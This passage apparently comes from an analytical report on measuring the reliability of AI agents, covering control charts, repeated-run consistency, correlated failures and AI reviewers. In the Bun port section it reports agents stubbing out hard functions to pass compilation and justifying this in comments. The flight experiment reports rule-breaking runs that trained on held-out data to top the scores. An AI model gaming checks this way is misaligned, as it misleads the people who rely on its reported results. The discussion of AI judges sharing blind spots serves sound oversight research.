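A task can move from one kind to another without anyone noticing. If a supplier handwrites a correction on an invoice, the agent should no longer copy the printed total, but it must first recognise that this invoice is different. *Improving healthcare through process standardization* (2019) used Lillrank's distinction to analyse a general hospital's efforts to standardise its work. A single case cannot show that sorting work this way improves results, so the scheme is best treated as a guide to choosing checks.

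### Charts for small batches

Many factories have never had long production runs. A small machine shop may turn three shafts of 25 mm, five of 40 mm and two of 12 mm in one morning, and a chart of their diameters would mostly show that the shafts are different sizes. For such work, quality engineers use short-run charts, which plot each item's deviation from its own target. Shafts that measure 25.004, 40.006 and 11.997 mm are plotted as +0.004, +0.006 and −0.003 mm. All ten shafts can then go on one chart, which tracks the lathe instead of any single product. If some sizes naturally vary more than others, the engineer also divides each deviation by the standard deviation for that size.

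A manager can do the same with an agent's tasks. Let *y* be 1 if a task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *p̂* be the predicted chance of success. The value to plot is

*z* = (*y* − *p̂*) / √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)).

If the prediction is right, *y* has mean *p̂* and variance *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), so *z* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every task, however hard it is.

Single tasks make a poor chart, though. In the running example, a routine task has a 99% chance of success, so a success scores +0.10 and a failure −9.95. A novel task has an 80% chance, so a success scores +0.50 and a failure −2.00. With limits at three standard deviations, each of the nine or so routine failures in a week would raise an alarm and no novel failure ever would. It works better to combine the week's results:

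*Z* = Σ(*y* − *p̂*) / √(Σ*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)).

In the usual week, with 29 expected defects, the standard deviation is about 5, so the limits are about 14 and 44, or wider if the errors cluster.

The combined score also allows for changes in the task mix, which can mislead an ordinary chart. If novel tasks grow to 30% of the work, expected defects rise to 67, and a week with 67 defects scores zero. If novel tasks shrink to 5% of the work while their defect rate doubles, an average week scores −2.4. Two such weeks combined score −3.4, which is outside the limits.

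All of this depends on *p̂*, which is a forecast of the agent's own performance. For a new type of task, there are no past results to base that forecast on. A shaft's target, by contrast, is set in the drawing before the lathe cuts anything, and it stays the same however badly the lathe performs. If the manager predicts that the agent will get 95% of tax filings right and it gets 80 of the first 100 right, the score is −6.9. The manager can't tell from the chart whether the agent has got worse or was never as good as predicted.

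A prediction that is too low can hide a decline. Suppose the manager predicts 80% accuracy and the agent gets 95 of the first 100 filings right, for a score of +3.75. If the agent's accuracy then drops to 80%, its score falls to zero, which looks like a return to normal.

Predictions can also be right on average without making the chart any better than an ordinary one. This happens if a manager predicts a 97.1% chance of success for every task and the task mix stays the same. The predictions have to separate hard tasks from easy ones before the agent starts. The manager also has to test them, for example by checking whether about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success do succeed. This test needs a fair number of similar tasks, since even with 100 the standard error of the observed rate is 4 percentage points.

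### How repetitive agent work is

The usage data on software work are only indirect evidence on this question. Most count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before merging them into the main code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found traceable use of AI in 17% of their pull requests by the end of the period. That figure measures how much of the work involves AI but not how similar the pull requests are, and two of them may have nothing in common.

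*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, and suggests that the agents' pull requests may be narrower in scope and therefore quicker to review. This would fit with agents doing mostly small, well-defined tasks, but the speed could also come from less careful review.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, sorted pull requests by type at a software company where developers had adopted AI tools. After adoption, pull requests per developer grew to 1.8 times their earlier level. New features grew to 2.1 times and bug fixes to 2.6 times, while maintenance, such as updating documentation, grew at the overall rate. The extra output was therefore not concentrated in maintenance, the type of work most likely to repeat. But the researchers sorted the pull requests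 largely by title, and bug fixes may differ greatly from one another.

The available data do not establish how much of an agent's work repeats. That amount also depends on whether the manager counts whole jobs or the steps within them.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have taken about a year to do it by hand. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased Claude model for much of the port.

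The port was a one-off job made up of highly repetitive steps. Sumner first worked out with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code and recorded the rules in a guide. He tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The agents later worked through about 16,000 compiler errors in much the same way.

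When the agents made the same mistake repeatedly, Sumner changed the procedure instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the main run, agents sharing a copy of the code began to interfere with each other's unfinished work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, some agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify this. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Deming would have recognised these changes as building quality in. Choosing Rust was another example, since its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun.

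The job also had an unusually clear specification, because the new program was meant to behave like the old one. Bun's tests made more than a million checks, and they could run unchanged on both versions because they were written in a third language. Sumner merged the port once all the tests passed on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

Even so, he reports 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and failed after it, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the agents translated a check that also added a file to a list. Rust runs that type of check in debug builds but leaves it out of release builds, so release builds never added the file, and a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes broke. In another case, the agents left a placeholder value in the code that reduced the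 number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Sumner says the port also fixed 128 bugs that could be reproduced in the old version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's claim that the new version was already in wide use.

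Sumner's account shows that agents can complete a very large one-off job when it divides into similar steps and has a detailed target. The account has no comparison group, and the 19 regressions are only the ones found so far. That count is also a poor basis for predicting how the next port will go, because that port may have much weaker tests.

### Merges and reverts at one company

Most agent work has no old version to compare with, so companies often judge it by whether reviewers accept the changes and whether anyone later has to undo them. The study of one company by He and colleagues has unusually detailed data on both, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

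The study compared the change in each developer's monthly output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effects of stable differences between developers and of changes that affected everyone equally. It cannot fully rule out that developers also changed how they worked when they adopted the tools.

Output roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI's contribution to that increase is less certain. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. In the basic model, the average gain after adoption was about 42%, but two alternative methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

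Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

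The usual quality measures changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, but after adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier merged change fell slightly. Soon after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the results support little beyond that.

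A merge rate measures how often pull requests pass review, which depends on the reviewers as well as the code. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pull requests are defective and reviewers reject only half of those. The merge rate is 95%, and 50 defective ones get through. If the reviewers become too busy and approve everything, the merge rate rises to 100% and all 100 defective ones get through.

The revert rate could also fail to reflect this, because a change is reverted only if someone notices a defect, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. If 50 defective changes escaped before and 100 afterwards, but the share reverted fell from 10% to 5%, there would be five reverts in each case. Neither rate measures whether a feature did what the customer wanted or whether the code had become harder to maintain. At this company, bug fixes grew faster than other work, but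 the researchers had no data from its issue tracker and could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code.

Other data suggest that thin review is not unusual. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in its open-source sample closed without explicit review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the share of AI pull requests with a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other pull requests, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The gap was much larger for the group the study calls fleet operators, whose review rate fell below 30%. Among repositories active throughout, their rate fell less, from about 50% in early 2024 to about 40%.

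By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments than people's, and took this as a sign of closer attention. But comment counts can mislead. At the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments, so the researchers had to remove those before counting.

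A company could measure escaped defects more directly by drawing a random sample of merged changes each month and having engineers check them carefully against the original requests. The sample should include changes that nobody reviewed the first time.

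## Repeated-run experiments: random variation in agent output

A random sample of finished work shows how often an agent failed, but not whether it would fail again on the same task. To find out, researchers give the agent the same task several times under the same conditions.

### Why identical runs differ

The random choice of each piece of text causes only part of the variation. Even when an operator turns that choice off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, the output can still vary because the hardware rounds its sums, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010. A language model's hardware keeps more digits but adds far more numbers. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling,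 as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

*MemCode* (2026) measured this remaining variation by running a memory system for language models six times at temperature zero on the same 1,540 questions. The highest and lowest scores differed by 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. Some of that difference may have come from the automatic judge scoring borderline answers inconsistently. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two temperatures, on 500 programming tasks. Even at temperature zero, the scores had standard deviations above 1.5 points. Runs began to diverge within the first few percent of their text.

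Whether a difference starts in the model or in a changed tool result, later steps can magnify it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe how errors grow with the equation

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *J*ₜ*e*ₜ + *ε*ₜ,

where *e*ₜ is the error after step *t*, *J*ₜ is the factor by which the next step magnifies or shrinks it, and *ε*ₜ is any new error. If every step magnified the error by 20%, an early slip would be 38 times as large after 20 steps. If every step shrank it by 20%, only about 1% would remain. The equation is an aid to thinking, since an agent's state is not a single number. It does help explain why an agent that tests its work at each step may recover from a slip, while one that misreads the request at the start may drift further away.

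### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

The agent in the running example succeeds on 80% of its novel tasks. It could be an erratic agent with an 80% chance of success on every task, or a predictable one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Running each task only once would not show which it is.

One measure that separates them is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k for that task is *p*ᵏ. Researchers average this over the tasks. For five attempts, the erratic agent scores 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the predictable agent scores 80%. A more lenient measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

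Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency with the formula

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ(2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²,

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs on task *t* that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which can be at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which equals (2*p̂* − 1)². A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half of them succeed.

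| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| At least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) | 99.2% | 80% |
| Success rate after removing the worst 20% of tasks | 80% | 100% |

If the manager has a test for sound work, repeating a task helps with the erratic agent, because at least one of three attempts will almost always be sound. The predictable agent fails on the same tasks however often it tries. Cai and colleagues write that extra sampling may reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged. The manager should instead find out which types of task the predictable agent fails on and give them to someone else. Reassigning tasks would not help with the erratic agent, which would still succeed 80% of the time on those that remain.

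Without a test, the manager can still compare runs, much as Deming had two clerks do the same calculation. Suppose the agent does each of the week's 100 novel tasks three times, and a person reviews any task where the results conflict. On average, the reviewer would see 48 of the erratic agent's tasks, and fewer than one defect would escape. The predictable agent's results never conflict, so the reviewer sees none of its tasks and all 20 defects escape.

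The manager can tell the two agents apart by running 20 tasks twice and grading the results. The erratic agent succeeds once and fails once on 32% of the tasks it does twice, so the chance that it shows no such split across 20 tasks is about 1 in 2,200.

### The Princeton experiments

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that may require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Each agent did each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

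Their main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. They define overall reliability as the average of three scores, for consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They report the severity of failures separately. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

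The two ranges are not directly comparable, though. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so it has little room to rise. The individual measures are more informative. The table compares two OpenAI models, using figures from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the dashboard's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column is estimated from the two before it.

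| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Random share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | about 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | about 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | about 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | about 33% |

With five runs per task, 1.25 × (1 − *C*)/4 estimates the average variance between runs of the same task. Dividing this by the total variance, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is overall accuracy, gives the share of variation that is random. This share would be 100% for the erratic agent and 0% for the predictable one. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was almost twice as accurate as GPT-5.2, but over half of the variation in its results was still random. On τ-bench, most of the variation in both models' results came from differences between tasks.

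An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score does not show that an agent is accurate. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) had the same outcome consistency, 0.84. Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. The expected score for a task is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5, where *p* is the probability of success, so the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. Princeton's formula describes only the runs that took place and does not correct for this. It replaced an earlier version that mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task whose five outcomes were not identical.

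To test robustness, the researchers had another model rewrite each prompt in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce. They divided accuracy on these versions by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. On GAIA, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. But a rewritten prompt may not mean quite the same thing as the original. In one of the paper's examples, which used a stronger rewriting setting than the main results did, "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me---three total".

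Most agents did well when the researchers injected faults, such as timeouts, into 20% of tool calls, but this may have been a mild test. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. At those rates, only 10.5% of the faults, or about 2% of all calls, would reach the agent as failures.

The study also covers only two benchmarks and uses one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each, so another scaffold might give different results. Five runs of each of 26 tasks also give less information than single runs of 130 separate tasks. If two-thirds of the variation lies between tasks, as it does for GPT-5.5, the design effect is about 3.7, and the 130 runs give about as much information as 35 independent ones. The 79.5% accuracy then has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points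 as an estimate for similar airline tasks in general. Rabanser and colleagues add that testing at temperature zero may overestimate reliability, since some agents need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

### Random and systematic failure in other studies

Agents in other studies from 2026 also fell somewhere between erratic and predictable. *Unsatz* (2026) tested scientific discovery on 80 simulated problems. Agents based on DeepSeek or Gemini solved a problem in 70% of later runs if they had solved it in the first run, and in 6% if they had not. The correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini, so about a third of the variation was random. The random share was about half for GPT and Claude, which had a smaller set of problems and solved about half of them. The repeated runs used new random noise seeds, which may account for some of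 the variation between runs.

Agents can reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether simulated investment returns were predictable, three times for each dataset. Two runs on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. An estimated 26% to 46% of the variance in a single decision came from the choice of run. An analyst who runs one of these agents only once would not see that a second run might reach the opposite conclusion.

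An agent's average score can stay steady across repeated runs even when its results on single tasks vary, because random successes and failures largely cancel out. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the erratic agent's score would have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, even though the outcome of every task was uncertain. Some papers do report little variation between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, the success rates of two models had standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 points over three full runs. Grading the same finished work three times produced almost as much variation (0.95 and 0.79 points for similar set-ups), so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from the grader. To show variation on single tasks, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports the share of tasks that succeed in at least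 one of three runs and the share that succeed in all three. For the erratic agent, these would be 99% and 51%.

*ARIA* (2026) ran six tests of car infotainment systems five times each, using an agent to operate the menus. Three of the tests gave the same result every time, and the one with the most complex navigation varied most. The agent never reached different verdicts on the same test, and the variation came from runs that stopped with an error. A manager can rerun those automatically because an error message is easy to detect, unlike a wrong verdict that looks normal.

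### Keeping the best of several attempts

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents a single task, which was to improve a working program that predicted whether flights would leave late. They scored each finished program on a million flights the agents had never seen. The score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. In the main study, they ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each.

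Results varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of different combinations. The typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, while the best and worst averages were 0.0095 apart. When two agents used the same model and were compared on three runs each, the worse one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. By the usual approximation, telling two such agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

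The original program scored 0.7148, and the median single attempt scored 0.7412. Taking the best of three attempts raised the median to 0.7493, which made the improvement over the original about 31% larger. Most of the benefit of extra attempts came from avoiding bad runs. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th-percentile score by 0.0240 but the 95th-percentile score by only 0.0076.

These figures exclude runs that broke the task's rules, for example by training the program on data meant only for checking it. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, but they included the seven highest scores. A manager who kept the best score would therefore tend to choose a rule-breaking program, and more runs would make this more likely. The programs also kept only about a third of their gains on flights from the following year. The benefit of repeating a task and keeping the best result therefore depends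 on how reliable the score is.

### Random variation and the factory analogy

Factories have always dealt with random variation, so randomness alone does not make their methods unsuitable for agents. Shewhart designed the control chart for machines that never cut two identical shafts. If each week's tasks are drawn at random from a stable mix, the erratic and predictable agents produce the same distribution of weekly failures. A control chart works equally well for both, but it cannot show which kind of agent the manager has.

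The steps an agent takes to reach a result can also vary between runs, whereas a lathe follows the same program for every shaft. Rabanser and colleagues compared how often agents used each type of action and in what order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using similar actions but only 0.53 for using them in a similar order. This variation makes it harder to build quality in by improving one step, because the next run may skip it. It also makes inspecting the finished product less reliable. In the flight experiment, the rule-breaking programs had excellent scores, and the researchers identified them by tracing how the code used the data.

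Different outputs may also be equally acceptable. On the shaft line, any deviation from 25.00 mm is an error, but two good summaries of a contract may share hardly a sentence. This makes comparing runs less useful, since a reviewer has to decide whether two different answers conflict. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may get past obstacles that would stop a more rigid one. They respond that users should weight or leave out each measure according to the job.

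Still, some variation is a defect even when each result would be acceptable alone. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five and denies it twice. If the policy left the decision open, an inspector who checked one reply at a time might pass all five, and could not see that customers in identical circumstances would get different treatment.

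Unlike a machine, an agent can repeat a task cheaply by starting again from a copy of the same files. A manager can therefore measure random variation even on a one-off task. Manufacturers measure it across many similar shafts, because a lathe cannot cut the same bar twice. In the flight experiment, one agent's runs would have cost about $0.08 each at list prices, and another's $1.86 on the same model. Both are less than the $5 human check in the running example.

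The copy has to include everything the agent can change. An agent that pays a real invoice five times has created a new problem.

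## Co-failure experiments: errors shared across tasks and models

Running one task several times shows how much an agent's results vary on that task. A company that runs hundreds of copies of an agent also needs to know whether they tend to fail together, because it may rely on one copy to catch another's mistakes.

A scratch can affect a single shaft, but if the drawing gives the wrong diameter, every shaft will be wrong in the same way, and comparing two of them will not reveal the error. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that spare parts add a lot of reliability because parts that wear out tend to fail independently, which may not be true of design faults. Copies of an AI model are like shafts made from the same faulty drawing because they share the same learned parameters. Any misconception in one copy is present in all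 of them, even if random variation makes it affect only some runs.

Factories have shared defects too. One mis-set lathe or bad delivery of steel can spoil hundreds of shafts, and a workshop that keeps good records can trace the batch and set it aside. But a bad delivery affects only the shafts cut from it, while a flaw in a model can affect every company that uses the model until someone corrects it or works around it.

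### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program independently and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. A program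 counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the failures had been independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

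Some programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and they forgot one of these cases. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that this happened because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because shared faults are more likely to survive testing. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

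Critics argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that nobody had produced data to support this. A NASA-led study had also found that failures were not independent in 20 programs written with a method close to the one the critics favoured.

The reply also shows that voting helped despite the shared failures. On average, one program failed with probability 0.0007, while three programs voting failed with probability 0.00004, a reduction of about 94%. If the programs had failed independently, the probability with voting would have been about 0.000001, judging by their individual failure counts.

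### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that does not require programmers to share a source or copy one another. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that an independently written program fails on input *x*. Two such programs both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

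E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard.

The effect is large in the running example. Suppose three agents each have its defect rates (1% on routine tasks, 20% on novel ones and 2.9% overall), and their failures are independent within each type. Any two of them fail together on

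0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.41%

of tasks, about five times the 0.08% that independence would predict from their overall rates. At least two of the three fail on 1.07% of tasks, instead of 0.25%. Voting still removes most of the defects, but far fewer than a manager who knew only the 2.9% rate would expect.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the variance becomes a covariance:

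E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

When inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if their failures were independent. So using several AI models helps most when different tasks are hard for different models.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five agent systems that used 23 models in total. The agents wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with an expected 115.36 if failures had been independent.

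Using another company's agent often didn't change which inputs caused failures. Both programs failed at least once in 158 pairs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many pairs written in different programming languages also had identical failures.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they do not.

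Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle mistake seems to come from difficulty, since the correct answer is clear. They found that the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted the inputs on which a majority of each group failed. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 per program to 130.99 per group. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The researchers conclude that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy even though failures are correlated.

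One program skews the averages because it failed on 10,469 inputs, which is 56% of all the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The 5,452 groups that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs, and never on more than 419. Voting removed mistakes that one program made alone, but not those that two members of a group shared.

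The study covers one specification, which appeared in print in 1986 and may have been in the models' training data. Each combination of agent system, model and language also produced only one program, so some of the differences between models may be random.

### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of problems. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared how the rest failed.

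If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For two programs that each fail four of ten tests, that is 1.6 shared failures. If they fail the same four, the overlap is three standard deviations above that average. The researchers calculated this score for pairs of programs and found a mean of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

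They also measured how much these shared failures reduce the benefit of voting. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is

(*R*_vote − *R*_one) / (*R*_indep − *R*_one),

where *R*_one is the average reliability of the group's members, *R*_vote is the reliability of the group when it votes, and *R*_indep is what that would be if failures were independent. A program or group counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the possible gain and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly at all.

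At first sight, this conflicts with the large drop in failures that Ron and colleagues report. But the two studies measure different things.

| | Ron and colleagues | Nogueira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work tested | One specification, a million inputs | 224 problems, about 30 tests each |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong result on one input | Failing any test on a problem |
| One program | 387 failures per million inputs | Reliability of 0.88 |
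| Three programs voting | 131 failures per million inputs | Reliability of 0.90 |

A program that fails on 10,469 inputs greatly raises the average number of failures, but it counts as only one unreliable program under the all-or-nothing rule. Voting looks much less effective when that rule is applied to the missile programs. It raised the share with no failures from 56% to 68%, and a rough calculation from the published failure counts suggests that it would have raised the share to about 89% if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved a little over a third of the possible gain, which is close to the 0.43 in the other study.

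Voting can score high for redundancy effectiveness without being the best choice. The strongest pair of models Nogueira and colleagues tested had a reliability of 0.97, while the better of the two, GPT-OSS, had 0.98 alone. A manager should therefore test the best single model before paying for several to vote. The researchers did not test the largest models, and they left out problems that most programs got right or failed badly, so the exact figures may not apply to other models or easier work.

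Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about programs written by people. Their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence that diversity improves reliability but no agreement on how much.

Programs can also be compared without voting. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Comparing two programs, like comparing repeated runs of one agent, misses any error they share, such as the same circle mistake.

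### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Many companies use one AI model to check another's work. This has the same weakness as voting if the reviewer tends to miss the errors that the agent makes. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 novel tasks wrong, and an AI reviewer would overlook a defect on 20% of tasks. If the two failures are independent, the reviewer misses four of the 20 defects on average. At a correlation of 0.2, it misses about seven, and at 0.5, it misses twelve.

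Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer in two public sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models in the smaller set were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

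Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models would be expected to agree more often than if they picked wrong answers at random. An error in the answer key would also raise agreement, because every model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong for the same choice. Such errors might explain part of another finding, that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong. On programming problems, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The two studies use different measures and tasks, so it is unclear from them whether shared errors grow or shrink as models improve.

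The effect on AI judges is easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

For example, suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, and the model it grades is right on 70%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks an extra 12% of answers as correct, and the model appears to be 82% accurate. Now suppose a better model is right on 90% of questions, including all those the judge gets right. Both are wrong on 10%, and if they again give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks 80% plus 6% as correct, so the better model appears to be only 86% accurate.

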